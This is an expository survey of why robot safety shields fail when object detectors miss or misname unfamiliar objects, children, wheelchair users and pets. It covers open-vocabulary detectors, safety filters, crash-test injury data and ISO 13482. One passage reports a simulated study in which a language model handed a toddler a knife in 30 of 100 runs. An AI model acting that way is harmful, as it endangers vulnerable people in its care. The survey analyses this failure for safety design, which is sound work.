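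Lee and colleagues compared several rules on one detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and names what is in each box. The detector had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar objects came from another collection, MS-COCO. The last column of the table applies their results to a robot that judges 500 objects an hour, 30 of them unfamiliar, the same 6% rate as in the earlier invented example.

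| Rule | AUROC | FPR95 | Unfamiliar objects accepted per hour, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.2% | 72.0% | 22 |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 60.3% | 18 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 96.9% | 29 |
| PLUM (Lee and colleagues' method) | 91.5% | 44.2% | 13 |

Even with an AUROC of 91.5%, the robot would accept 13 unfamiliar objects every hour. It would also reject 5% of the 470 familiar ones, or about 24, so more than half of the roughly 40 objects it rejected would be familiar. A looser threshold would reduce these false alarms but let more unfamiliar objects through.

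Maximum softmax and energy have almost the same AUROC, but their FPR95 differs by nearly 15 points. FPR95 is more useful here because a robot has to use a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. Results also depend on the data. The Mahalanobis rule came last in the table but had an AUROC of 88.1% when the known classes came from driving footage instead.

PLUM does better partly because it uses the earlier layer, and partly because it compares each box only with boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. With a single threshold for all boxes, the share of familiar objects rejected ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% depending on the type of box. This matters for a home robot, which often works so close to objects that they extend past the edge of its camera image. PLUM's limit on false alarms assumes that the boxes it uses for comparison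 are statistically like those it processes later, which may not hold in a new home. It also has the usual trouble with lookalikes, and accepted one zebra as a horse.

### Objects that never get a box

All these rules judge objects that a detector has already found. A detector typically produces around a thousand candidate boxes per image and discards those whose confidence is below a threshold. It has learned from photographs in which people drew boxes only around objects of the known classes. If one of those photographs included a cat and "cat" wasn't a known class, training would have taught the detector to treat the cat as background.

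Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that AUROC and FPR95 ignore objects the detector doesn't box, because those objects never get a score. In the standard benchmark, a common detector trained on the PASCAL VOC classes found nothing in 27% of the images in one set of unfamiliar objects and 36% in another. One trained on driving footage found nothing in as many as 59%.

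The paper then removed images that contained known classes by mistake, sorted the rest by how closely their contents resembled the known classes, and counted how many unfamiliar objects the systems found and flagged. On average, the systems caught about 14% of objects similar to the known classes, such as foxes and zebras. For the least similar objects, the average was about 3% with rules based on logits and 9% with rules based on features. At these rates, a robot that met 30 unfamiliar objects an hour would flag about four if they were similar to the known classes, and between one and three if they were among the least similar. PLUM is newer and wasn't in the test, but it works only on boxes the detector has kept, so it can't recover objects the detector missed.

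Unfamiliar objects that resembled a known class were easier to detect but more likely to be misnamed, while very different ones mostly went undetected. If homes follow the same pattern, a detector trained to recognize dogs may label a visitor's ferret a dog and miss an oxygen tube on the carpet, which resembles none of its known classes.

Ignoring an unfamiliar object is usually worse for a shield than misnaming it, although Montoya and colleagues consider the two potentially equally hazardous. If the detector calls a cat a cushion, the robot still detects an object and its location. A rejection rule may catch the mistake, and a rule about keeping clear of all detected objects would still apply. If the detector misses the cat entirely, the shield receives the same label as for an empty hallway. Misnaming can also cause harm, for example if a robot that is tidying up puts the cat in a storage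 box.

### Training a detector to say "unknown"

Open-world object detection tries to solve this by giving the detector an "unknown" class, but nobody can supply labelled examples of everything else. One common solution is to make labels from the detector's own output during training. The software takes the proposed boxes that match no labelled object, then marks the most object-like as "unknown" and the rest as background. Other methods train a separate score for "objectness", the likelihood that a box contains any object.

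Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, show how easily detectors treat unknown objects as background. They followed 15,704 unfamiliar objects through three versions of a detector trained on 20 classes. The first version could answer only with those classes. For 32.7% of the objects, no candidate box covered the object well enough to count. The detector misnamed all of the other 67.3%, labelling trucks as cars 66% of the time, for example.

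The second version, which had an extra "not known" output, reduced misnaming to 0.4% but found only 0.52% of the unfamiliar objects. The detector keeps only 100 boxes per image, and most of these were patches of background. A typical patch of background had a "not known" probability of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for an unfamiliar object. The detector therefore discarded 61.1% of the objects after correctly labelling them "unknown". Background probably scored higher because a bare wall resembles no known class, whereas an unfamiliar object often resembles one.

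Reversing the ranking alone raised the share found to 37.6%. The third version added a small network that predicts how tightly a box fits the object inside it, regardless of what the object is. This network trains only on known objects, but its predictions carry over fairly well to new ones. This version found 43.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the known classes. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison found 24.6%.

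This large improvement suggests that much of the problem lies in how detectors select their output, which is easier to fix than a failure to register the object. But more than half of the unfamiliar objects still went undetected, even though they were common things such as trucks, which were unfamiliar only because the researchers had left them out of training.

### "Unknown animal"

"Unknown" covers both a cat and a fallen umbrella, though only one of them is likely to move. Some newer detectors therefore try to give unfamiliar objects a coarse label such as "unknown animal". This could help a shield a great deal. If its vocabulary included a proposition `near_animal`, the hot-drink rule could become

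`G(holding_hot → ¬(near_person ∨ near_animal))`

where ∨ means "or". The rule would then cover cats, ferrets and other animals that nobody had listed individually, as long as the detector found them and put them in the right group.

Detectors so far often fail to assign unfamiliar objects to even the right broad category. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) introduced BOUND, a detector that places unfamiliar objects in a hierarchy of categories. In its first test on a standard benchmark, BOUND found 20.9% of the unfamiliar objects and put 29.9% of those in the right category, so only about 6% of all the unfamiliar objects got a correct coarse label. On a second benchmark, where the training classes left out whole categories such as food, its category was right at most 5% of the time. A detector can't learn what food looks like in general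 without labeled examples of food.

BOUND did much better on a collection of about 1,200 classes split at random into known and unknown. With a simple three-level hierarchy, it chose the right category for 79.5% of the unfamiliar objects it found, compared with 38.1% for a five-level hierarchy. It still found only about 27% of all the unfamiliar objects. Its designers think detectors of this kind are biased towards objects that look like known ones because they learn "objectness" only from known classes.

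*NEST* also assigns coarse labels. It represents each category as a region of feature space around its known members, and learns how much room to leave for unknown ones by temporarily removing known classes during training. For example, it removes "giraffe" from the list and learns to place giraffes under "animal" using the remaining animals. With 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it correctly categorised 49.5% of the unfamiliar objects it detected, or 26.7% of all unfamiliar objects including those it missed. These labels would be a useful addition to a safety rule about animals, but too unreliable for the rule to depend on.

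### Tests on indoor robots

Most of these results come from collections of photographs. Roboticists have long recognised the problem, and Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, warned that a robot's classifier should not "silently fail by confidently misclassifying novel observations". But the tests on robots have been small. In the *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper*, a team in a home-robot competition reported that it had used the Mahalanobis rule on household objects the organisers had kept secret, and that the rule recognised "some of the unknown objects". *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) described a robot arm that sorted known objects into one bin and unknown ones into another. Its method did better than two earlier ones in five tasks with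 three to 11 objects each.

In a more recent experiment, a humanoid robot finds objects before trying to name them, the reverse of the usual order. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, took 7,500 pictures of the empty table in front of the robot, under different lighting and from different angles. They trained a network to reconstruct the empty table from a camera image, even when there are objects on it. Wherever the reconstruction differs from the real image, something must be on the table. A second network then names each object, choosing from about 43,000 nouns.

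The main test used 585 images of 28 objects, many of them overlapping, upside down or partly hidden. The system's average precision, which rises with well-placed, correctly named boxes and falls with false ones, was 47.1%, or 59.0% when the researchers gave it a list of possible names. On further test sets, including one with 48 rarer objects such as karabiners and an audio amplifier, up to 82.6% of its detections and names were correct. It outperformed three well-known detectors that recognise a wide range of classes.

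The first half of this system is more valuable for a shield, because an object keeps its bounding box even if the second network misnames it. However, the robot needs a reference for what the empty scene looks like. That is practical for a fixed table but much harder for a living-room floor, where shoes, bags and chairs move every day and the system could flag each of them as an object that doesn't belong. The system also ignores everything beyond the edge of the table, so it would not detect a child standing next to the table.

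## Widening the vocabulary with open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever classes its user types in. A household could add "ferret" or "oxygen tube" to this list, called the query set, without any retraining. These detectors can recognise far more things than those trained on a fixed list, and the newest are much better at returning nothing when a named thing is absent. However, they still report only what is in the query set, and a shield can use a new name only if one of its rules covers it.

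### Matching regions to names

Most open-vocabulary detectors build on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the internet and their captions. Training moves each image's embedding, a list of numbers much like a feature vector, towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and text therefore end up in one space, where a picture of a cat lies close to the words "a photo of a cat". The detector proposes regions of the camera image, embeds each one, and gives it the closest name in the query set:

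predicted class = argmax_i sim(e, t_i)

Here e is the region's embedding, t_i is the embedding of the i-th name, and sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose the query set is "cushion", "mug" and "lamp", and a region showing a sleeping cat has similarities of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.12 to them. The detector labels the cat a cushion. Softmax would make this wrong label look almost certain, giving "cushion" more than 99.9%, because CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying it. If somebody adds "cat" to the query set and its similarity is 0.29, the detector labels the cat correctly from then on.

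Adding the right name doesn't always work this well. Detectors learn to draw and classify boxes from a limited set of labelled classes. *Partition, Refine, and Detect* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found that this training broadens those classes until they include similar new ones. A detector trained on boxes around dogs but not ferrets may still label a ferret "dog", even with both names on the list.

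### The query set as a closed world

Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that the query set brings back the closed-set assumption. Open-vocabulary detectors treat every object as a member of some queried class, just as older classifiers treated every object as a member of some training class. CLIP's training data surely included thousands of cats, but CLIP can't identify a cat if "cat" isn't among the queries.

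The researchers ran seven detectors twice on each of 4,952 photographs from MS-COCO, which has labels for 80 classes. In the first run, the query set held all 80 classes, and the researchers kept the correct detections. In the second, they removed the classes that were in the photograph from the query set, so every detection had to be a mistake. For a picture of a cat on a couch, the query set would have neither "cat" nor "couch". Ideally, the mistakes would get low scores, and a threshold could separate them from the correct detections.

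When the threshold kept 95% of the correct detections, precision (the share of the remaining detections that were correct) was between 5.9% and 21.9%. Even the best detector let through about 50,000 mistakes, or ten per photograph. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the remaining detections correct discarded more than half of the correct ones for every detector. The test is harsh because half the runs had no right answer, and a robot with a sensible list of object names would do better.

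Most of these detectors already had a "background" entry meant to catch everything else. The researchers tried adding decoy entries, either random strings of letters or random embeddings, and the results varied widely. For one detector, 100 random strings raised precision from 5.9% to 27.0% but eliminated about 15% of the correct detections. For another, 100 random embeddings removed every mistake but left only 371 of 14,670 correct detections.

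Typing in a whole dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues added more and more related classes to the query sets of image classifiers, the classifiers got worse both at naming known objects and at rejecting unknown ones. Each extra name is another chance of an accidental match. They didn't repeat this test with detectors, but *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports something similar for a popular one, Grounding DINO. Its precision was 60.4% when the researchers queried the classes separately and 11.1% when they queried them all at once. (It found under 4% of the objects either way, and aerial photographs are a long way from a living room.)

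### SAM 3 and the option of "none"

Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one short noun phrase at a time and outlines everything in the image that matches it. Names don't compete, so a cat need not be labelled a cushion just because "mug" and "lamp" fit even worse. *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3* (2026) found that comparing SAM 3's image features directly with class names gives no meaningful results, so the model doesn't work by picking the closest name.

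SAM 3 estimates a presence score, which is the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. It also estimates the probability that a particular outline matches the phrase, assuming that something does. It multiplies the two and keeps outlines that score at least 0.5. If the presence score for "cushion" is 0.2, no outline can score higher than 0.2, so SAM 3 returns nothing.

Much of the model's ability to return nothing when a named thing is absent comes from training on "hard negatives", which are plausible names for things that aren't in the picture. Carion and colleagues measured how well the model detects whether a named thing is present, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In short training runs, using 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68. The finished model scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

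A retest from November 2026 suggests a large improvement on earlier systems. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) queried models for things that were absent from the images. SAM 3 correctly returned nothing 99.6% of the time, compared with 38.4% for Grounded SAM 2, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM 3's predecessor. The 99.6% is an average over three tests, and two of them use phrases such as "camouflaged object" that SAM 3 hardly ever accepts even when the image contains one, so its results on those two count for little. But for the average to be that high, its rate on the third test, which uses ordinary object names, must be at least about 98.8%.

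That is good enough for a short list but awkward for a very long one. If SAM 3 wrongly accepted 1% of absent names, a robot that queried 1,000 of them would get about ten false reports per image. Querying that many names would also be slow. UNVEIL, Wu and colleagues' modified SAM 3, is about as fast as the original and takes 129 milliseconds for one phrase and 232 for eight. If the time kept growing at that rate, 1,000 phrases would take roughly 15 seconds.

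SAM 3 also makes the opposite mistake of rejecting things that are there. On photographs of transparent objects, it accepted "glass" 93% of the time and "see-through object" 1% of the time, although an internal map located the objects almost equally well for both phrases. On pictures of camouflaged animals, it accepted the species name 67% of the time and "camouflaged animal" 6% of the time. The updated version, SAM 3.1, behaves similarly. This could be a problem for shields, because a safety rule is more likely to need a phrase like "fragile object" than the name of a particular object.

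Other models are sensitive to wording too. In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors that place objects in three dimensions. The average precision of one, which builds on SAM 3, fell from 18.6 to 5.4 when they replaced the prompt "car" with "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". They concluded that the detectors locate objects well and mostly go wrong in naming them, for example by taking a fireplace for a television. That seems too generous for homes, because in one collection of scanned rooms the best detector located only 38.9% of the objects, whatever it called them. Gladkova and colleagues also criticise the common practice of querying only the classes present in each image, which a robot in a real home would not be told. Testing this way nearly doubled one detector's score on the same rooms.

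A misleading setting can also cause SAM 3 to misidentify an object. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited 2,146 images so that a wrong name looked plausible. When they put a teddy bear in a snowy scene and prompted SAM 3 with "polar bear", it outlined the teddy bear with high confidence.

Fine-tuning can also make the model report objects that aren't there. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on pictures of damaged buildings, without any prompts for absent objects. It got better at finding cracks, but it then returned a crack for the prompt "car". Training the model on prompts for absent objects as well addresses this, and a company that tuned SAM 3 on household objects would need to do the same.

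*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts and found that later releases were not necessarily better at recognising them.

SAM 3 is a promising way to check an ordinary detector's labels. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) gives the example of a detector that labels an elephant a cow. The system prompts SAM 3 with "cow", finds no match at that spot, and marks the object as unknown. It beat every earlier method in the paper's comparison that needs no extra training. In the hallway example, the same check might flag the toddler whom the detector mistook for a doll. It can't recover objects that the first detector failed to box. The standard tests also never show familiar and unfamiliar objects in the same image, although they would appear together in any home.

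### Recognition without a list

A VLM can write the query set. In *VL-SAM-v3* (2026), a VLM proposes names for what is in the image, and a detector then looks for them. No one has to type the queries, but errors in them carry over to the detections, so if the VLM leaves out the cat, the detector won't look for one.

AnomNOVIC, Allgeuer and colleagues' system for comparing a table with its reconstruction of the empty table, needs no query set. The team trained the first network, an autoencoder, on photographs of the table with two to 25 pictures of objects pasted into each. The network had to reproduce the table without the objects and mark where they had been. The second network, a classifier called NOVIC, generates each object's name piece by piece, so nobody has to supply a list of possible names.

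AnomNOVIC's vocabulary of about 43,000 nouns makes a big difference with unusual objects. On the test set with 48 rarer objects, its accuracy was up to 82.6%, compared with 14.2% for YOLOE, the best other model that also works without prompts. YOLOE has a built-in list of 4,585 tags. AnomNOVIC produced names as specific as "fine tooth comb" and "electronic voltmeter".

Most of its remaining errors are in naming objects. On the main test, with a fairly loose standard for box placement, its best average precision was about 91% when names were ignored and about 50% when they had to be correct.

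The system also worked away from tables, with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, but the training pictures still have to cover everything that counts as normal there. It takes about half a second to process each image, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres.

### A tortoise and no rule about animals

Suppose a family adds "tortoise" to the query set of their tea-carrying robot, and the detector then finds their tortoise every time. The hot-drink rule still has no proposition for animals, so the tortoise gets no more protection than the cat in the hallway did. The table shows the verdict when the robot is holding tea and its next step would bring it within a metre of the tortoise.

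| Query set | Whom the rule protects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| person | people | allowed |
| person, tortoise | people | allowed |
| person, cat, dog | people and animals | allowed, unless the detector takes the tortoise for a cat or dog |
| person, cat, dog, tortoise | people and animals | blocked |

The last row needs the broader rule with `near_animal` and a link from the class "tortoise" to that proposition. Software could make the link using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with tortoises under reptiles and reptiles under animals. The same method would work on names from AnomNOVIC.

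Hierarchies of nouns are less useful when the danger comes from an object's condition. A mug has the same place in WordNet whether it is empty or full of boiling water, and a bottle of bleach is classed as a bottle. To evaluate a proposition such as "the mug is hot", the shield needs another source of information, such as a thermal camera or a record of who has just used the kettle.

Adding a name to the query set can still help existing rules work correctly. Suppose a tidying robot may pick up only shoes and toys. If "tortoise" isn't in the query set, the detector might label a tortoise as a shoe, and the rule would let the robot pick it up. The correct label would stop the robot, even though no rule mentions animals.

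### Detectors inside safety filters

Two recent safety filters take the name and the constraint from the same phrase, so they never have one without the other. These filters adjust a robot's motion commands as it moves, whereas the shields described earlier allow or block whole actions.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built one for mobile robots that takes spoken-style instructions such as "Don't go under the standing desk". It works in three stages:

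1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the instruction into a form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a distance to keep and speed limits.
2. An open-vocabulary network finds roughly where the named object is, and a second network supplies accurate outlines. Depth readings then place the object on the robot's map.
3. The filter simulates possible movements a short time ahead. If the planned command would break the constraint, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

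The researchers ran each instruction five times in simulated homes, gardens and garages. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 35 seconds, hit nothing and obeyed the instruction throughout. The last column gives the success rate of a filter that only avoids collisions.

| Instruction | Runs | Instruction obeyed | Success | Success, collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
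| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Two instructions at once | 15 | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague, such as "Be extra careful near stairs" | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

These are strong results, though from few runs and with perfect sensors. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight. In many of the failures, the robot harmlessly ran out of time because the system had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planner. This is a mild form of the freezing-robot problem. A missed detection is worse, since the constraint then has no object to apply to. The team also tried the filter on a real robot in a cluttered office, and the robot kept clear of the standing desk.

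The filter protects only what somebody has mentioned. If the owner warns the robot about the desk and forgets the tortoise, only the desk gets a constraint. (CORE, which writes its own rules from camera images, doesn't depend on the owner's memory.)

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter for robot arms that identifies the hazard automatically. A neural network controls the arm by turning camera images and instructions directly into movement commands. At the start of each task, a vision-language model names one object in the scene that the arm should not touch. Grounding DINO finds that object in the camera images, and the system uses depth readings to fit an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a control barrier function adjusts each command to keep them clear of the hazard. If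 the hazard moves, the system tracks it in the video and moves its ellipsoid to match.

Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. The test counted even a one-millimetre nudge as a collision. The rate of actual contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. A real arm touched the hazard, a bottle or box, in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it.

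The detector was responsible for only a small part of the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres away during the task, the collision rate was 22.44% with the full system and 18.43% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and position. Running the detector repeatedly instead of tracking the hazard gave a rate of 30.13%, about the same as leaving the ellipsoid where it started, partly because the system rejected new detections too far from the last accepted one.

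In six of 624 simulated runs, the VLM gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object. The average collision rate did not reveal the error because it was the same as with a corrected name. A wrong name is especially hard to notice in a system like this because the filter still works as designed, but around an object that didn't need protecting.

The filter also identifies only one hazard, at the start, and never checks for others, so a cat that jumps onto the table a few seconds later gets no ellipsoid. If no command can satisfy all the constraints, the current version executes the neural network's original command and logs it. Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviour as future work, and a home robot would need it, because the filter matters most in tight spots where no command is safe.

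## Children, pets and bodies that person detectors miss

A detector with "person" in its query set can still miss some of the people in a house. Toddlers, wheelchair users and anyone lying on the floor are among the most likely to be missed, and many of them are easier for a robot to injure than a healthy, standing adult. There is little evidence on how often detectors miss them indoors, and even less for pets. Crash tests provide better evidence of what happens when a robot hits a small child.

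### How `near_person` comes out false

To compute `near_person`, a robot typically finds a person in the camera image, estimates the distance and compares it with the one-metre limit. Some systems also locate the person's joints, a step called pose estimation. Each step can go wrong when a body differs from those the designers expected.

Person detectors often miss people because of gaps in their training data. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none showing people with disabilities playing sports, making art or doing everyday tasks. Part of the reason is that wheelchair users can find it hard to travel to a laboratory or get through a motion-capture rig.

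A high camera can also lose sight of people near the floor as the robot approaches them. Suppose a robot's only camera sits 1.2 metres above the floor, points straight ahead and sees 30 degrees below the horizontal. At a distance of d metres, the lowest point it can see is 1.2 − 0.58d metres above the floor. A person lying on the floor, whose body rises about 25 centimetres, drops out of the image once the robot is closer than about 1.65 metres. A crawling baby 40 centimetres high disappears at about 1.4 metres. Both leave the image before the robot comes within a metre of them, so `near_person` can never become true for either unless the robot remembers what it saw earlier or has another sensor. Tilting the camera down fixes this but worsens its view of faces and tabletops.

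A robot can correctly detect a child as a person and still overestimate how far away the child is. This can happen when a robot with a single camera estimates distance from how tall a person looks, which requires an assumption about the person's actual height. If the software assumes 1.7 metres, it places a toddler one metre tall at 1.7 times the true distance. The estimate then falls below one metre only when the child is within about 59 centimetres. A depth sensor avoids this error.

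Blankets, furniture and equipment can also hide much of a body. Huang and colleagues show a widely used pose model placing both of a wheelchair user's shins on one hand because the chair hid the legs. This error would not affect the hot-drink rule much, since the robot would still detect a person, but it could matter if the robot's arm reached past the person's knees. In another image, the model failed to detect a wheelchair dancer at all, so `near_person` would be false.

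### Measured gaps

Some of the best figures on how often detectors miss children come from road scenes. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

That number probably doesn't apply indoors. Children in street photographs are often far away and cover few pixels, which would make a person of any age hard to detect. A toddler two metres from a home robot fills much more of the image, so this part of the gap should shrink. But homes add difficulties that streets mostly lack, such as children who crawl, hide under tables or stand so close that the camera sees only the top of a head. The road results are a good reason to test detectors separately on children, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the indoor miss rate.

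*SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues, 2026) is a large indoor collection of recordings of 46 people walking, sitting, exercising and falling. About 15 of its 66 hours cover wheelchair use. It contains 5,406 falls, 840 of them involving wheelchairs, but these totals count each fall once per camera. The main room had eight cameras, so the number of separate falls is probably around 700.

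The participants were 18 to 58 years old. That is a wider range than in the earlier fall datasets whose ages the paper lists, one of which had only participants aged 18 to 24, but it leaves out children and the older people for whom falls are most dangerous. Fixed cameras recorded the participants acting out a set sequence of movements in response to audio instructions, whereas a robot's camera moves and may approach a fallen person from the feet.

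The researchers compared models that use only the positions of the joints with models that also use image features. The joint-based models performed best when the surroundings changed. Adding image features to a simple joint-based model improved results in the laboratory, most clearly for wheelchair users, but made them worse in a real home with five new participants, probably because the image features were too specific to the laboratory. If a company tests its robot on its own premises, the version that performs better for wheelchair users there may perform worse in a customer's home.

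These scores cover only people a detector has already boxed, so they don't measure how often detectors miss people on the floor. A safety rule also can't rely on the "fall" label alone, because that label ends when the person reaches the ground and "lie down" begins. A robot that enters the room a minute later meets someone lying down, and has to keep its distance whether or not it can tell that they fell.

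Measured detection rates for people with limb differences seem to be even scarcer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their software for generating pictures of wheelchair users assumes every user has four limbs. They interviewed two people with limb loss and concluded that deleting joints from the existing body model would not represent such users properly.

### Animals on the floor

The standard photograph collections used to train detectors include cats and dogs, so many detectors can recognise these pets in ordinary poses. They have less visual evidence for a cat under a duvet, and fewer training examples of rabbits and tortoises. No one seems to have published a test that measures how often a home robot detects live or dummy pets as it drives towards them indoors.

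The nearest controlled experiment used garden robots. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of robotic lawnmower into dead hedgehogs of four weight classes. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing under 200 grams. Some mowers did extensive damage, while others consistently did none. The safer models tended to have pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive, so the differences came from mechanical design, not from recognising the animal.

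The injury findings don't apply in the living room, because a living animal might run away and a robot with an arm has no spinning blades. The detection failure is more relevant there. A hamster or a newborn kitten weighs less than 200 grams, so a robot whose bumper needs a firm push to register a collision could roll one along the floor without detecting it.

Robots can also fail to recognize people lying on the floor. In 2015 the Guardian reported that a robot vacuum in South Korea had sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. A vacuum designed around furniture legs and standing people treats hair on the floor as dirt.

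### A toddler and a knife

A robot can also correctly detect a child and still do something dangerous. A December 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows programme tested how language models handle such risks in six everyday scenarios, comparing a text version with a simulated robot. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

The paper cautions that its rates are not real-world rates. Even within the simulation, 100 runs leave a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Nobody knows how often a toddler would ask a real home robot for a knife, but the result shows that a model can make this mistake often enough to matter when one does.

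For a shield's designers, it is important to separate two failures here. If the robot mistakes the toddler for a doll or an adult, the label is wrong, and better perception would help. If the planner has the information that the recipient is a toddler and fetches the knife anyway, its judgement of the risk is wrong, and no improvement to the detector would change that. Catching bad judgement is exactly what shields are for. A suitable rule would be

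`G(holding_knife → ¬near_child)`

This rule needs more from perception than the hot-drink rule, which only requires the detector to recognise the toddler as a person. A ban on carrying knives near any person would stop the robot from helping an adult to cook, so the vocabulary needs a separate proposition for children, and the detector has to tell a small adult from a tall child. If it labels a ten-year-old as an adult, `near_person` is still correct, but `near_child` is wrongly false and the shield allows the knife.

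### What a collision does to a small body

When a shield misses a child, the next protection is often a limit on how fast or how hard the robot can hit anyone. Many of these limits come from work with industrial robots. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, examined the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Most of those limits were preliminary because they came from unverified published data, so the researchers ran an experiment with 112 participants to provide better ones.

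Better limits for factory workers may still be wrong for a toddler, because the robot can hit a different part of the body. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into two crash-test dummies, one representing an average American man (1.8 metres, 81.5 kilograms) and the other a child of three to five (1 metre, 15 kilograms). The robot weighed 60 kilograms alone and 133 with a dummy passenger. It struck the man's lower legs but could reach the child's chest or head.

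| Speed at impact | Child: serious head injury | Child: serious chest injury | Adult: broken shinbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | very low risk | no significant risk | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | very low risk | no significant risk | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14% | 32% (60 kg robot), 51% (133 kg) | 33.2% |

At the highest speed, the child also had a 20% risk of a serious neck injury. The child's score on the head injury criterion, a standard measure based on how violently the head accelerates over 15 milliseconds, rose from 44 at 1.5 metres per second to 549 at 3.1. The car industry treats 500, or about a 5% chance of serious injury, as the acceptable limit.

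A home robot will rarely travel at 3.1 metres per second, but a toddler running towards it adds to the speed at which they collide. Paez-Granados and Billard also modelled head impacts for people of other weights. In their model, children aged 3 to 12 have a 5% chance of a skull fracture at a combined speed of 1.41 metres per second. A child walking towards a robot that moves at one metre per second could produce that speed.

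The same model predicts concussion in children under 18 kilograms at only 0.15 metres per second, slower than almost any useful robot moves. This is hard to reconcile with the crash tests, where a hit at 1.0 metre per second scored only 10 on the head injury criterion. The skull-fracture figure fits those measurements better. The dummies couldn't register internal head injuries, so the tests don't rule out the concussion prediction, but it would be unwise to base a speed limit on that prediction alone.

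A fall can do more harm than the bump that causes it. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough for a probable serious injury. The adult dummy fell in three trials and hit its head that hard in one. Hitting the ground was dangerous at both low and high speeds. The injury rate at home should be lower, because carpet is softer than concrete and a dummy can't put out its hands. But a robot whose force limit prevents bruises can still knock over a child who is learning to walk.

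Fracture risk also varies among adults. Paez-Granados and Billard report that it is 1.89 times as high for women over 70. If that multiplier applies directly, the 7.7% risk of a broken shinbone at one metre per second becomes about 15%. The study considered a heavy robot in pedestrian areas, but its model suggests that making a robot lighter does little to reduce the risk until the weight falls well below 20 kilograms.

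### What ISO 13482 asks of manufacturers

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that help people in daily life. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers users "irrespective of age or capability". It requires manufacturers to identify the hazards of each design and to give particular attention to the physical condition of anyone exposed to the robot. They must also consider people and domestic animals that move unexpectedly, for example by jumping in front of the robot from the side or from above.

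The edition bases much of its protection on "safety-related objects", which it defines as humans, domestic animals and property to be protected from harm. When the robot detects such an object in the safeguarded space around it, it must respond, for instance by slowing down or changing course. If the object enters a smaller protective stop space, the robot must stop.

The standard therefore covers pets, unlike the hot-drink rule. However, according to a note, the kinds of animals to be protected depend on the robot's intended use. A manufacturer could reasonably plan for cats and dogs but not tortoises, leaving the robot with the same gap as a shield that has no "tortoise" class. The response also starts only when the robot detects something. If the sensors miss a child, the standard's only protection is the limits on speed and force.

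The 2014 edition acknowledges that those limits rest on little data. It notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time, and the research it mentions on pain tolerance concerned adults. It says future editions may include fuller numbers for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

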